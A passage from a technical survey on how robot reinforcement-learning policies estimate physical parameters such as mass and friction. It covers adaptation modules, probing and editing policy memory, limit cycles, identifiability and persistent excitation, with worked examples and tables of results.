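Kumar, Li and colleagues therefore added a third phase, freezing the adaptation module and training the base policy further on its imperfect estimates. In simulated trials of up to 20 seconds, the average time before a fall rose from 11.4 to 14.0 seconds, close to the 14.2 seconds of a policy with privileged information. When they held the vector at its first estimate, the robot lasted only 7.1 seconds. They ran ten episodes per policy, so the exact differences are uncertain. But motion became much smoother with the third phase, which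 suggests that the original policy had reacted to errors in the vector as if they were real changes in the environment.

A robot arm's motion reveals nothing about an object it hasn't touched yet. In *Rapid Motor Adaptation for Robotic Manipulator Arms*, Liang, Ellis and Henriques (2024) therefore gave the adaptation module depth images as well as the history. Of the 71 privileged values, 64 formed a learned label for the object's identity and category, used in place of a description of its shape.

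Liang and colleagues tested what the vector holds only indirectly, by removing parts of the system. When the simulated arm turned taps, success fell from 62.7% to 57.6% without the object labels and to 47.0% without the depth images. The vector apparently carried information about the tap's shape that the arm could get only from the camera. When the arm picked up and placed everyday objects, success fell from 73.8% to 70.4% without the labels and to 68.1% without the images, drops not much larger than the reported spread of 4.5 points for the full method. In turning taps, the arm succeeded 76.2% of the time with the true vector, so its estimate was missing much of what the policy could have used.

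### Why did estimating a code beat estimating the parameters?

Explicit estimation did worse than the cautious policy in the A1 test, even though it gave the policy more information. Kumar and colleagues offer two reasons. Different parameters can have the same effect on the motion, and a compressed vector avoids some of that ambiguity. The vector also doesn't have to be physically accurate, as long as it leads to the right action.

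A propeller illustrates the first reason. Its thrust is $c\,\Omega^2$, where $\Omega$ is its speed and $c$ depends on its shape. In arbitrary units, a propeller with $c=4$ and a top speed of 1 has the same maximum thrust as one with $c=1$ and a top speed of 2, namely 4. Suppose the two are equally likely and the drone's motion can't distinguish them. A network that minimizes squared error will then output the averages, $c=2.5$ and a top speed of 1.5, which describe a propeller with a maximum thrust of about 5.6. That is 40% more than either real propeller has. A code that contains the maximum thrust itself would be 4 in both cases, with nothing to average. (Averaging isn't always harmful. For the block in the first section, the average mass and average motor strength keep the ratio that the arm needs.)

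The second reason is that a module predicting the latent vector can be less accurate about parameters that hardly affect walking, because an error in a parameter changes the vector roughly in proportion to how strongly the encoder responds to that parameter. The explicit estimator had to predict all twelve motor strengths, which made up most of the A1's 17 parameters and varied by only 10% in either direction.

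The hand results partly support this account. In simulation, Qi and colleagues' method earned a rotation reward of 222, compared with 174 for explicit estimation, 176 for a policy trained by domain randomization and 234 for the policy given the true vector. Reducing nine values to eight can't explain much of that advantage, so the form of the code probably matters more than its length. On the real hand, with heavy objects, their policy turned the object by an average of 24 radians per trial, compared with about 10 for either alternative. The explicit policy turned objects slightly faster than the more cautious domain-randomized policy but dropped them sooner. On the A1, explicit estimation likewise produced longer walks than the domain-randomized policy but fewer successes. A policy that treats wrong estimates as true would behave this way.

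The gap may have other causes. Neither study reports how the explicit policy performs with the *true* parameters. A policy given raw masses and friction coefficients may learn less well than one given a trained encoder's output, in which case part of the gap would not come from estimation. The A1 test also changed the physics so often that about 40% of the half-second histories would have contained a change, which may have especially hurt explicit estimation. Those changes can't explain the hand result, though, because the object there normally stayed the same throughout an episode. Yu and colleagues' results on simpler tasks also show that explicit estimation can work.

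Zhang, Zhang and Mueller (2026), in *Interpreting Control Latents for System Identification via Conditional Flow Matching*, tested the ambiguity. Their drone policy used an eight-number vector, and they trained a generative model to turn each vector into many possible sets of 19 physical parameters. For comparison, they trained a regression model that gave one set of parameters per vector. They put the decoded parameters into a conventional drone controller and compared its motor commands with the policy's commands on recordings of real flights.

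On the fastest flight, the commands based on the generative model had a correlation of 0.72 with the policy's commands, compared with 0.08 for those based on the regression model, and about half the error. When the researchers hung a 100-gram weight off-centre on the hovering drone, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.61 respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the vector represents a family of drones that would behave alike, not one particular drone. The propeller example shows why averaging over such a family can produce a drone that doesn't belong to it.

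The evidence is indirect because the test compares motor commands rather than checking the decoded parameters against the drone's measured ones. The training objective, unlike RMA's, also included a term that trained a decoder to reconstruct the physical parameters from the privileged vector, so reward alone did not determine what the vector contained. Even with this term, a single set of parameters described the vector poorly.

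### Changes to the method since 2025

Much of the recent work tries to close the gap between the vector the encoder produces and the one the robot can estimate. *RAIWAY* (2026), a paper on a two-legged robot with wheels, describes a method called regularized online adaptation, which trains the encoder and the adaptation module at the same time and penalizes the encoder for information that the history can't predict. Zhang and colleagues used a similar scheme, with two extra terms in the training loss:

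$$\lambda_1\lVert z_t-\operatorname{sg}[\hat z_t]\rVert^2+\lambda_2\lVert \operatorname{sg}[z_t]-\hat z_t\rVert^2 .$$

The symbol $\operatorname{sg}$ means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first term pulls the encoder toward what the module can estimate, and the second pulls the module toward the encoder. An encoder that produced the same vector for every environment would satisfy both terms perfectly, so Zhang and colleagues added another term to keep the vectors varied. The vector's contents therefore depend on what the robot can infer as well as on what helps it earn reward. This method would have addressed the problem on Cassie during the first phase instead of afterwards.

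Arora and Ratha (2026), in *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head*, kept the two phases but trained the student with a loss that adds the squared error in the action to the squared error in the vector. An error in the vector therefore raises the loss more if it changes how the robot moves. *Feeling Through the Load* (2026), on quadrupeds that carry loads, changes the order of the training data. The estimator learns first from runs in which the policy receives the true vector, then from runs in which the policy receives the estimator's output.

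Other groups have gone back to predicting physical quantities. The adaptation modules in *FT-WBC* (2026), for legged robots with arms, predict the privileged values themselves. *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) estimates joint range and trunk mass. As a compromise, *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) predicts the overall force on the robot along three axes. This avoids much of the ambiguity in payload properties, because loads that exert the same force count as the same.

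Physical estimates have the advantage that they can be combined with information from other sources. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Phys2Real*, trained a robot arm to push a T-shaped block with a small weight hidden at one end. While the arm isn't touching the block, the history contains little evidence about its centre of mass. They therefore trained ten networks to estimate the centre of mass from the history, each with its own uncertainty, and asked GPT-5, a model that can interpret images, for another estimate based on photographs. With estimates $\theta_1,\theta_2$ and uncertainties $\sigma_1,\sigma_2$, the policy receives

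$$\hat\theta=\frac{\theta_1/\sigma_1^2+\theta_2/\sigma_2^2}{1/\sigma_1^2+1/\sigma_2^2},$$

which gives more weight to the more certain source. GPT-5 could not have supplied an estimate of an extrinsics vector, whose numbers have no meaning outside the network that uses them.

With the weight at the top of the T, the real arm succeeded in 57% of attempts, compared with 23% for a policy trained by domain randomization. With the weight at the bottom, the figures were 100% and 79%. These results show that explicit estimates can help when only one parameter is important and the policy has some measure of how uncertain the estimates are. The comparison policy received no estimate, so the results don't show that explicit estimates are better than a learned vector.

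## Does reading a parameter out of the memory show that the policy uses it?

A parameter is *decodable* if a probe can predict it from the policy's hidden state. The policy *uses* the parameter if changing the stored information, and nothing else, would change the policy's actions. The policy *needs* the parameter if it would perform worse without that information. A probe tests only for decodability. The hidden state can carry information that never affects an action, and a policy can use information it doesn't need, for example because the current observation also contains it.

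Even a perfect probe score is compatible with a policy that estimates nothing. In the second section's example, $x(t+1)=2x(t)+b\,u(t)$, the motor strength $b$ was unknown and could be anything from 1 to 4. One rule that kept the system stable was $u(t)=0.4\,u(t-1)-0.8\,x(t)$, whose only memory is its own last command. Suppose every episode starts at $x(0)=1$ with no earlier command. The rule's first command is then $-0.8$, which moves $x$ to $2-0.8b$, and its second command is

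$$u(1)=0.4(-0.8)-0.8(2-0.8b)=0.64\,b-1.92 .$$

A linear probe on this single stored number predicts $b$ without error, but the rule applies the same two coefficients to every motor without identifying the motor. The command contains information about $b$ because it responds to $x$, which the motor has already moved. The same can happen in any memory that compresses recent motion, because mass and friction affect that motion.

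### What a probe's score needs beside it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) ran most of the comparisons that a probe needs. They studied a recurrent agent that plays Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The agent learned from reward, without a built-in model of the game. Each of its three recurrent layers has 32 numbers for every square. Linear probes used these numbers to predict the direction from which the agent would next step onto the square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions for all the squares amount to a plan.

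The simplest check is to compare the probe's accuracy with guessing. In OpenAI's test for cube mass, a probe that always answered "heavy" could have exceeded 60% accuracy. The problem was more extreme for Bush and colleagues, because the agent never visits many of the squares, so "never" is usually the right answer. They scored each possible answer separately and averaged the scores, so that a probe couldn't do well by always giving the most common one.

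A second possibility is that the probe would score just as well on an untrained network, so researchers need to test one as a baseline. This baseline doesn't isolate the effect of randomized physics, because a policy trained with fixed physics also learns to track its own motion and may encode some information about mass for that reason alone. Researchers therefore also need to probe a policy trained without randomization, as Siekmann and colleagues did.

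The probe may also be doing the identification itself. A network can't add information to the history it receives, but it may make the information there easier to read. The motor's strength is $b=(x(1)-2x(0))/u(0)$, and a linear probe can't compute this from raw readings with varied starting points. If a linear probe succeeds on the memory but fails on the raw history, the network has done at least part of the calculation. If it succeeds on both, the score isn't evidence that the network did any of it. Bush and colleagues gave the same kind of probe the raw Sokoban board, and it did far worse than the probe on the memory. A single observation is enough for that comparison because the board shows the full state of the game, but a robot study would need a stretch of recent sensor readings and commands.

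Physical constants usually stay the same throughout an episode, so a probe trained on some time steps of an episode and tested on others can output the right value just by identifying the episode. Researchers should therefore test the probe on environments that were not in its training data.

Finally, a large probe can recover $b$ from almost any faithful record of the past. The smallest probes of Bush and colleagues had 160 adjustable numbers, while the probe that Akkaya and colleagues used on the robot hand's memory had more than 65,000 weights. This makes the missing comparison with an untrained network more important, though it doesn't invalidate the result of Akkaya and colleagues.

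| Control | Akkaya and colleagues, hand | Siekmann and colleagues, Cassie | Eschmann and colleagues, quadrotors | Bush and colleagues, Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | score at the first step, close to guessing | not reported | built into $R^2$ | score averaged over possible answers |
| Untrained network | not reported | not reported | not reported | early stages of training |
| Policy trained without randomization | not reported | yes | not reported | not applicable |
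| Probe on raw history | not reported | not reported | not reported | yes, on the raw board |
| Test on new environments | yes | not stated | not stated | yes, on separate levels |
| Limited probe | one hidden layer | network of unstated size | linear, 16 inputs | linear, 160 weights |

None of the three robot studies in the table reports a probe on the raw history or on an untrained network. Both probes would take little extra work, because the simulated episodes that produce the hidden states also produce the sensor readings, and an untrained network can process those readings.

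### Taking the memory away

Even with all these controls, a probe can't show that a policy uses what the probe reads. To show that, researchers have to change the memory and see what happens to the actions.

The crudest intervention is to erase the whole memory. When Akkaya and colleagues did this to the robot hand's policy, the next cube flips were slower. The value that replaces the memory matters, though, because a policy may never have encountered an all-zero memory in the middle of a task and may fail for that reason alone.

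Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019), in *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, avoided this problem by freezing the memory at its average value in normal operation. Their agents controlled simulated Fetch or Jaco robot arms, which had to reach a target seen through a camera. Some agents also received joint readings. With the memory frozen, the success rate fell by 1 to 8 percentage points for agents trained without randomization and by 16 to 33 points for agents trained with it. For example, the success rate of Fetch agents trained with randomization but without joint readings fell from 98% to 66%.

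Dai and colleagues randomized only colours and textures. This made their agents depend on their memory, but not because they were identifying any physics. The colours and textures changed at every time step, so the memory may have helped the agents keep track of the target despite the changes. A policy that does badly without its memory is therefore not necessarily performing system identification, even if it was trained with randomization.

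Dai and colleagues also measured how much the networks' internal states overlapped across test scenes with extra objects, altered lighting or a shifted camera. The overlap was greater in every layer of the agents trained with randomization. They conclude that these agents had become largely insensitive to visual differences and had not developed a separate strategy for each scene. Ignoring colour is appropriate because the colour of a table doesn't change where the arm should go, whereas mass often does change the right action. Randomizing a property can therefore lead a network either to store it or to ignore it, and freezing the memory can have a large effect in either case.

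In another test, they reset the recurrent layer's weights to their initial random values, and nearly all of the agents still performed almost as well. Apparently a memory can matter to performance even if training has hardly shaped it, which is another reason to probe untrained networks.

A walking robot can sometimes do without its policy's memory. In *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023) trained LSTMs to control a simulated four-legged robot. Training traced the effects of one policy's memory over 16 time steps (320 milliseconds) and another's over only 4. The 4-step policy was worse at recovering from sideways pushes, and it kept walking when the researchers set its memory to zero. Even if a probe could read friction from that memory, the robot wouldn't need the information to walk on flat ground.

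A policy may rely more on its memory when recovering from a push. In *Neural dynamics of robust legged robots*, Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2024) held selected neurons at their average over a stride while pushing the robot sideways for 80 milliseconds. They found that recurrent activity contributed to recovery and identified the neurons that mattered most. Whether a policy needs its memory can therefore depend on the test conditions.

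Eschmann and colleagues switched on their flight policy, with a blank memory, on a real quadrotor already moving at 4.5 metres per second, and the quadrotor recovered. The policy can't have needed information from earlier in the flight to do this, but it may have depended on what it gathered in the first fraction of a second after it was switched on. Erasing the memory at every step would test whether it did.

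### Changing one thing in the memory

Erasing the policy's memory removes its record of the robot's recent motion along with any estimate of the robot's mass. A test of whether the policy uses mass should therefore change the information about mass and, as far as possible, nothing else.

One way to test whether a policy uses a stored estimate of its load is to swap hidden states between two robots. Researchers could run the same walking policy on both, one with a heavy load and one with a light load, and make the swap when both are at the same point in their stride. If the policy uses the estimate, the lightly loaded robot should at first push as if it were carrying the heavy load, then correct itself as new evidence arrives. Swapping hidden states between two robots with equal loads would show how much disruption the swap itself causes.

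Akkaya and colleagues created a similar mismatch by keeping the hand's memory and redrawing the physics, but the new physics could also loosen the grip. Swapping memories doesn't change the physics. The robot doesn't have to move, since researchers can give the policy the same observation with each memory and compare the two commands.

The unknown-motor example shows how to test whether a controller uses an estimate of $b$. After two commands, the rule that never computes $b$ has stored $-1.28$ if $b=1$ and $0.64$ if $b=4$. Replacing the first memory with the second raises the next command by $0.4\times1.92\approx0.77$, whatever the value of $x$. In a controller that stores an estimate of $b$ and commands $u=-2x/b$, the same replacement changes the command from $-2x$ to $-0.5x$, an increase of 1.5 at $x=1$ and a decrease of 1.5 at $x=-1$. A stronger motor needs a smaller command in either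 direction, and only the estimating controller's command changes in that way. A probe would read $b$ perfectly from both memories, and both controllers' actions depend on what their memory contains, so neither fact distinguishes the two controllers.

The same comparison could help with the quadrotors. A running correction for height would add roughly the same amount to every command, while an estimate of the thrust-to-weight ratio should also change how strongly the policy responds to an error.

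Another way is to edit the hidden state along the direction that the probe reads. If a linear probe predicts $\hat\mu=w^\top z+c$, then replacing the state $z$ with

$$z'=z+\alpha\,\frac{w}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

raises the prediction by exactly $\alpha$. If the policy uses this information, its command should change as it does in an environment where the true parameter is larger by $\alpha$. Edits of the same size in random directions provide the comparison.

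Bush and colleagues ran a test of this kind. They designed Sokoban levels with a short and a long route to the same goal, where the agent would normally take the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the memory at squares along the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the vector for the direction they wanted the agent to move. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, for each layer they edited.

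| Edited layer | Agent's own route, probe vectors | Agent's own route, random vectors | Route of a box, probe vectors | Route of a box, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 34% | 56% | 32% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% | 73% | 31% |
| 3 | 99% | 28% | 81% | 4% |

The edits worked much better with the probe's vectors than with random vectors of similar size, which is good evidence that the agent uses the information the probe reads. But the random vectors still produced the long route about 30% of the time in most cases, with wide variation between sets of vectors. Apparently, any kind of disturbance can keep the agent from taking the short route. A robot study that edited a memory and reported only that the gait changed would therefore be very weak evidence that the policy uses the parameter read from that memory.

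Two features make the test easier in Sokoban than on a robot. The agent's memory has the same layout as the board, so the researchers knew where to make each edit. They were also editing the agent's plans, so it was obvious how its behaviour should change. For a stored friction coefficient, they would first have to work out how each motor command should change.

The timing of an edit is another difficulty. Rush and colleagues (2023) displaced the walking policy's memory along the directions in which it varied most. Displacements along the memory's usual path shifted the timing of the gait, but those at right angles to it had almost no effect. In both cases, the memory returned to its normal course within half a stride. The directions didn't come from a probe, so the result isn't evidence about mass or friction. It does suggest that researchers should compare edits made at the same point in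 the stride, and that a single edit may fade too quickly to have much effect. Bush and colleagues repeated most of their edits at every step.

A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. Suppose a memory contains two copies of $b$, and the probe reads one while the policy reads the other. Editing the probe's copy would not change the policy's actions, even though the policy uses $b$.

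Editing internal activity can change the behavior of large robot policies too. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, studied policies made by training image-and-text models to output robot commands. They found internal units associated with words such as "fast" and "slow" and held the activity of small groups of them constant. In simulation, the robot's gripper moved 28% further on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. They also applied the method to a real arm, with randomly chosen units as one of the comparisons. But these units represent concepts from language, and the experiments didn't test for an estimate of mass or friction.

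None of the hand, walking and flying studies in the earlier sections reports swapping hidden states between environments, or editing a memory along a probe's direction for a physical parameter. The closest tests are on systems whose designers had built a separate input for the estimate, and so knew where to intervene. Yu and colleagues' hopper did worse when they held its friction input at an outdated value, and Cassie fell sooner when Kumar, Li and colleagues held its extrinsics vector at the first estimate.

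### Is a cycle an alternative to an estimate?

Li and colleagues describe recurrent memory without mentioning physical parameters. They trained policies to navigate mazes, seeing only a three-by-three window around themselves, and to play simple video games. Each policy attempted the same maze or level several times in a row and kept its memory between attempts. Once it had found a good route, its hidden state followed a *limit cycle*, a closed loop that it repeated on every attempt and returned to after a disturbance.

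To check the stability, Li and colleagues ran pairs of simulations that differed by a tiny disturbance and averaged $\log(\delta_{t+1}/\delta_t)$, where $\delta_t$ is the distance between the two runs at step $t$. A negative average means the disturbance dies away. The averages were consistently negative for trained policies and positive for untrained ones.

Part of the repetition comes from the task. Each attempt begins in the same place, so a policy that repeats its route also receives the same observations. Walking is repetitive too, which is why Rush and colleagues in 2024 called cyclic activity in a walking policy unsurprising. More interestingly, similar routes produced cycles close to each other in the memory. The correlation between the arrangement of the routes and that of the cycles stayed above 0.7 in all ten dimensions that Li and colleagues examined. In an untrained network constrained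 to produce the same actions, it fell sharply after the first three.

They also ran an intervention similar to a swap, giving a policy a memory state from the cycle for the best route but randomizing all except the dimensions most closely aligned with behaviour. The policy typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of about 250. Randomizing only the aligned dimensions removed this advantage. This is stronger evidence than any of the robot probes provides that a policy uses specific contents of its memory, although the contents here concern a route rather than a physical constant.

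A limit cycle and a stored parameter are compatible. Suppose the memory of a walking policy follows

$$z_t=c(\mu)+r\,(\cos\omega t,\ \sin\omega t),$$

where the centre $c$ depends on the mass $\mu$ of the load. The state goes round a stable cycle, but its average over one stride is $c(\mu)$, and a probe could read the mass from that. Li and colleagues themselves used the centre of each cycle to represent it. The return to the cycle after a disturbance also fits, because a policy that estimates mass should correct a false estimate as new evidence comes in. A cycle whose position or shape varies with the physics is therefore one way of storing information about the physics.

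The harder problem is that the cycle may reflect only the robot's behaviour. A heavily loaded robot usually walks differently, so a probe could read the load from a memory that tracked only the gait. Li and colleagues tested mazes and games without randomized masses or friction, so their experiments can't settle this for robots. They leave continuous control tasks without repeated episodes to future work.

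Varying the gait without changing the physics would help show whether a probe for mass relies on the gait. Rush and colleagues found in 2024 that the memory's cycle stretched as the commanded speed rose from 0.8 to 2 metres per second, although the robot was the same. Researchers could train the probe at one speed and test it at another. It should remain accurate if the memory holds an estimate of mass separate from the gait, but its predictions should drift with the speed if it relies on the gait.

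## Why are some parameters encoded and others ignored?

The Rubik's cube policy's memory contained much more information about the cube's size than about its mass, and Cassie's policies tracked the pelvis's centre of mass much better than joint damping. A policy's memory may lack a parameter for several reasons. The best action may not depend on the parameter, or one response may work well enough for every value. The parameter may affect the motion only in combination with another. The policy may also control the robot so well that the robot's motion never provides evidence of the parameter's value.

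### What a parameter is worth

Let $u^*(\mu)$ be the best command when a parameter has the value $\mu$, and suppose that giving a different command $u$ costs $\tfrac{\kappa}{2}(u-u^*(\mu))^2$ in reward. Suppose also that the best command shifts by $s$ for each unit of $\mu$, and that the simulator draws $\mu$ with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. A policy that ignores $\mu$ does best by always giving the average of the best commands, and its average loss is

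$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\kappa\,s^2\sigma^2 .$$

This is the most reward a policy could gain by storing $\mu$. It is zero if the parameter doesn't change the best command, and small if the parameter's range is narrow or mistakes reduce reward only slightly. Reinforcement learning may also fail to achieve a small gain, because rewards vary by chance from one episode to the next.

A parameter can matter in one task and not in another. In *Learning to See Physical Properties with Active Sensing Motor Policies*, Margolis, Fu and colleagues (2023) commanded a simulated four-legged robot to walk at one metre per second on ground with friction coefficients from 0.25 to 3. Without a load, it kept its speed on all but the most slippery ground. When it dragged a one-kilogram load, it slowed down as friction increased. The real robot was faster cutting across grass than staying on the pavement (23 seconds against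 26), but when it dragged a suitcase, the pavement was faster (45 seconds against 48). Friction therefore affects the choice of route mainly when the robot is dragging something. It may still affect the best leg movements in either case, since a policy may keep its speed constant by adjusting them.

Training doesn't add information about a parameter that is useless for earning reward, but the reward doesn't penalize storing that information either, so a probe may still find some. Siekmann and colleagues found, for example, that the physics could be roughly estimated from a recurrent network trained without randomization.

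### When one response covers the range

Even a parameter that changes the best action may not be worth storing if a fixed rule works across the whole range, as the cautious gain does for motors with strengths between 1 and 2. In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) found an example on a real four-legged robot, the Laikago. Their policy was a small memoryless network that adjusted a rough reference gait. It received an estimate of the body's velocity, and the robot's joints were soft, meaning the motors pushed only gently towards their target angles.

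Xie and colleagues trained trotting and pacing policies without randomizing the physics, and the policies worked on the real robot without further training, although earlier work on the same robot model had failed to transfer directly. In simulation, the trotting policies stayed upright with an average of 9 extra kilograms and the pacing policies with 20. On the real robot, the limits were 10 kilograms for trotting and 8 for pacing. The test required the robot to keep its balance for ten seconds but not to walk at the right speed, and the researchers tested only one policy per gait on the real robot.

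They then changed one design choice at a time, removing the velocity estimate from the pacing policy or making the trotting policy's joints four times as stiff. They trained each version with and without randomized mass, inertia, joint stiffness and delay. The table shows whether the policies worked on the robot and the largest disturbances they survived in simulation, averaged over three training runs.

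| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, original design | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | worked |
| Pace, no velocity estimate | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | failed |
| Same, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | failed |
| Trot, original design | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | worked |
| Trot, stiff joints | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | failed |
| Same, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | failed |

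Randomization made the policies much more tolerant of delay but mostly didn't help otherwise, even with mass, which was itself randomized. It also made the original trotting policy more cautious, lowering its top speed from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second. Xie and colleagues conclude that randomization is "neither necessary nor sufficient" in some settings, and they recommend randomizing only the parameters that cause trouble. For example, a policy trained with only delays randomized tolerated 32 milliseconds of delay instead of 17, both in simulation and on the robot.

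Soft joints help explain why this robot's policy had so little to identify. When a foot lands earlier than expected, a soft leg gives way, while a stiff one keeps pushing towards its target angle. The hardware and the low-level controller therefore absorb variation that the policy would otherwise have to handle. The failed designs are weaker evidence about memory, because Xie and colleagues trained only memoryless networks. A recurrent policy might have recovered the missing velocity from successive joint readings. Xie and colleagues also accept that policies which adapt to difficult terrain need both a history and randomized surroundings.

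In *Crossing the Gap*, Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020) compared policies with and without memory. They trained policies in simulation to control a Sawyer arm in three tasks: reaching a point above a table, pushing a puck to a target, and tilting a plate to slide an object to a target. They then recorded 469 attempts on the real arm. Some policies trained with up to 67 randomized parameters. Others trained with fixed physics and small random forces, redrawn at every time step. Such forces average to zero and leave nothing lasting to identify, so these policies could learn only to correct errors as they arose. The table shows success rates on the real arm, each from 21 attempts.

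| Training | Reaching, memoryless | Reaching, LSTM | Pushing, memoryless | Pushing, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed physics | 19% | 0% | 19% | 10% |
| Randomized parameters | 62% | 14% | 33% | 33% |
| Random forces | 86% | 10% | 81% | 38% |

The memoryless policy trained with random forces did far better at pushing than the one trained with randomized parameters. The difference at reaching could be chance. The random forces also took a few hours to tune, compared with several days for the randomized parameters. Even the best policy succeeded in only one of seven attempts at tilting the plate.

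The LSTMs did poorly, whereas the LSTM in Peng and colleagues' pushing experiment had the highest success rate. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that their episodes of six to eight seconds were too short for a policy to learn about its environment, or that the LSTMs needed more tuning. The second explanation is plausible for pushing, because with randomized parameters the LSTM succeeded only a third of the time even in simulation. But for reaching, it succeeded 99% of the time in simulation and 14% on the real arm. The benchmark shows that a fixed response can be enough for reaching and pushing, but not that a well-trained policy with memory would have no advantage.

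Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, trained three algorithms on 18 simulated control tasks with five widths of randomization. All three could benefit from randomization, but the effect depended on the task, the width and the physics used for testing, so a result from one robot, such as the Laikago, is a poor guide to another.

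### Parameters that never act alone

Some parameters leave no separate trace in the motion, so no policy can learn them, however useful they would be. The block in the first section, whose motion reveals only the ratio of motor strength to mass, was one example. A hovering craft is another. If its mass is $m$ and its propellers produce a thrust of $c\,u$ in response to the command $u$, its vertical acceleration is

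$$\frac{c\,u-mg}{m}=\frac{c}{m}\,u-g .$$

Doubling both $c$ and $m$ leaves the motion unchanged, so every history $h$ is equally probable under $(c,m)$ and $(2c,2m)$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\frac{p(c,m\mid h)}{p(2c,2m\mid h)}=\frac{p(c,m)}{p(2c,2m)} .$$

The right-hand side doesn't contain $h$, so the craft's motion can't make either of the two more likely relative to the other, however long it flies. Control theorists call a parameter *identifiable* if the data can determine it, so here $c/m$ is identifiable, but $c$ and $m$ individually are not. The thrust-to-weight ratio that Eschmann and colleagues read from their flight policy is $c/m$ multiplied by known constants.

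A probe for mass can nevertheless score well above zero, because a craft that accelerates strongly for a given command is more likely to be light. Suppose the simulator draws $\log c$ and $\log m$ independently, with variances $\sigma_c^2$ and $\sigma_m^2$, and the memory contains $\log(c/m)$ exactly. A linear probe for $\log m$ then reaches

$$R^2=\frac{\sigma_m^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_m^2},$$

which is 0.5 if the variances are equal. A middling score for mass could therefore mean that a policy has learned the ratio perfectly and can never learn the mass.

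Additional evidence can make a parameter identifiable. If someone rests a weight of $w$ kilograms on the craft, its response to a command changes from $c/m$ to $c/(m+w)$, and the two values together determine $m$ and $c$. But the policy would need the value of $w$ to work them out. In other cases the ambiguity remains. *Learning What Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions a four-legged robot on ice, where it can be hard to tell whether odd motion comes from the ground or a worn motor.

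They measure how much the data can reveal with the *Fisher information matrix*, which records how strongly small changes in the parameters alter the probability of the observed motion. For the craft, with acceleration measured under noise of variance $\sigma^2$, it is

$$\frac{\sum_t u_t^2}{\sigma^2}\,vv^\top,\qquad v=\Big(\frac1m,\,-\frac{c}{m^2}\Big).$$

The matrix gives zero information in the direction $(c,m)$, in which both parameters grow in proportion. Yu, Wang and colleagues computed the matrix for 26 robots and found that the information was often concentrated in a few physical parameters. If the same is true of the simulators in the earlier studies, which randomized dozens of parameters, there may have been little information about most of those parameters for any memory to encode.

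Valassakis and colleagues blame the same ambiguity for the poor results of two methods that infer the physics and pass the result to the policy. One method turned a short test motion into a ten-number code. The codes for three very different sets of physics largely overlapped on a two-dimensional map. When the researchers replaced the code with random noise, the success rate on a simulated reaching task fell from 95% to 2%. The policy therefore depended on a code that distinguished poorly between environments, although the noise could also have disrupted the policy because it was unlike anything in training.

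### How good control hides the evidence

An identifiable parameter can still go unlearned if the policy never makes the motion that would reveal it. The system

$$x(t+1)=a\,x(t)+b\,u(t)$$

has two unknowns, and varied commands would reveal both. But if the controller always uses $u=-0.7\,x$, the data contain only

$$x(t+1)=(a-0.7\,b)\,x(t).$$

If $x$ halves at every step, then $a-0.7b=0.5$. Both $a=1.2$, $b=1$ and $a=1.9$, $b=2$ satisfy this equation, since $1.2-0.7=0.5$ and $1.9-1.4=0.5$. More data of the same kind won't help distinguish these pairs. Åström's lecture *Adaptive Control* (2020) gives the general rule that, under the feedback $u=-kx$, the pair $(a+\alpha k,\;b+\alpha)$ fits as well as $(a,b)$ for every number $\alpha$.

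The ambiguity is harmless while the gain stays at 0.7, but it makes the controller harder to improve. To bring $x$ to zero in one step, the controller needs a gain of $a/b$, which is 1.2 for one pair and 0.95 for the other. If it uses 1.2 when the true values are $a = 1.9$ and $b = 2$, each step turns $x$ into $-0.5x$, so $x$ shrinks no faster than it did with a gain of 0.7.

One extra push is enough to tell the two values of $b$ apart. With $x=1$ and $u=-0.7+0.5$, the next value is 1 if $b=1$ and 1.5 if $b=2$. A rule that reacts to the previous reading, $u(t)=-0.7\,x(t-1)$, would also work, because $a$ and $b$ then multiply different quantities. A neural network's commands are rarely exactly proportional to the error, so its data usually contain some evidence about both $a$ and $b$. But close to a steady state almost any smooth rule is nearly proportional, and that evidence can be too weak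 to distinguish from noise.

*Persistent excitation* is the formal requirement that commands be varied enough. For a command signal $u$, let $r(j)$ be the long-run average of $u(t)\,u(t-j)$. The signal is persistently exciting of order $n$ if the $n\times n$ matrix with entries $r(i-j)$ is positive definite, which roughly means that the signal is varied enough to determine $n$ unknown coefficients. A constant command of 1 has $r(j)=1$ for every $j$, so its $2\times2$ matrix has determinant zero and its order is 1. A single sine wave has order 2.

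When the craft hovers at a constant command $u$, we can learn only that $(c/m)\,u=g$. If the simulator also randomizes gravity, as Akkaya and colleagues did for the hand, hovering can't separate $c/m$ from $g$. Moving up and down can, because $c/m$ is the slope of acceleration against command and $-g$ is the intercept. No motion can separate $c$ from $m$.

Friction is a clear example for walking robots. In the standard model, a foot that presses down with force $N$ slips only when the sideways force $F$ exceeds $fN$, where $f$ is the friction coefficient. As long as the foot grips, the motion is the same for every $f$ above $F/N$, so a robot that never slips can learn only a lower bound on $f$.

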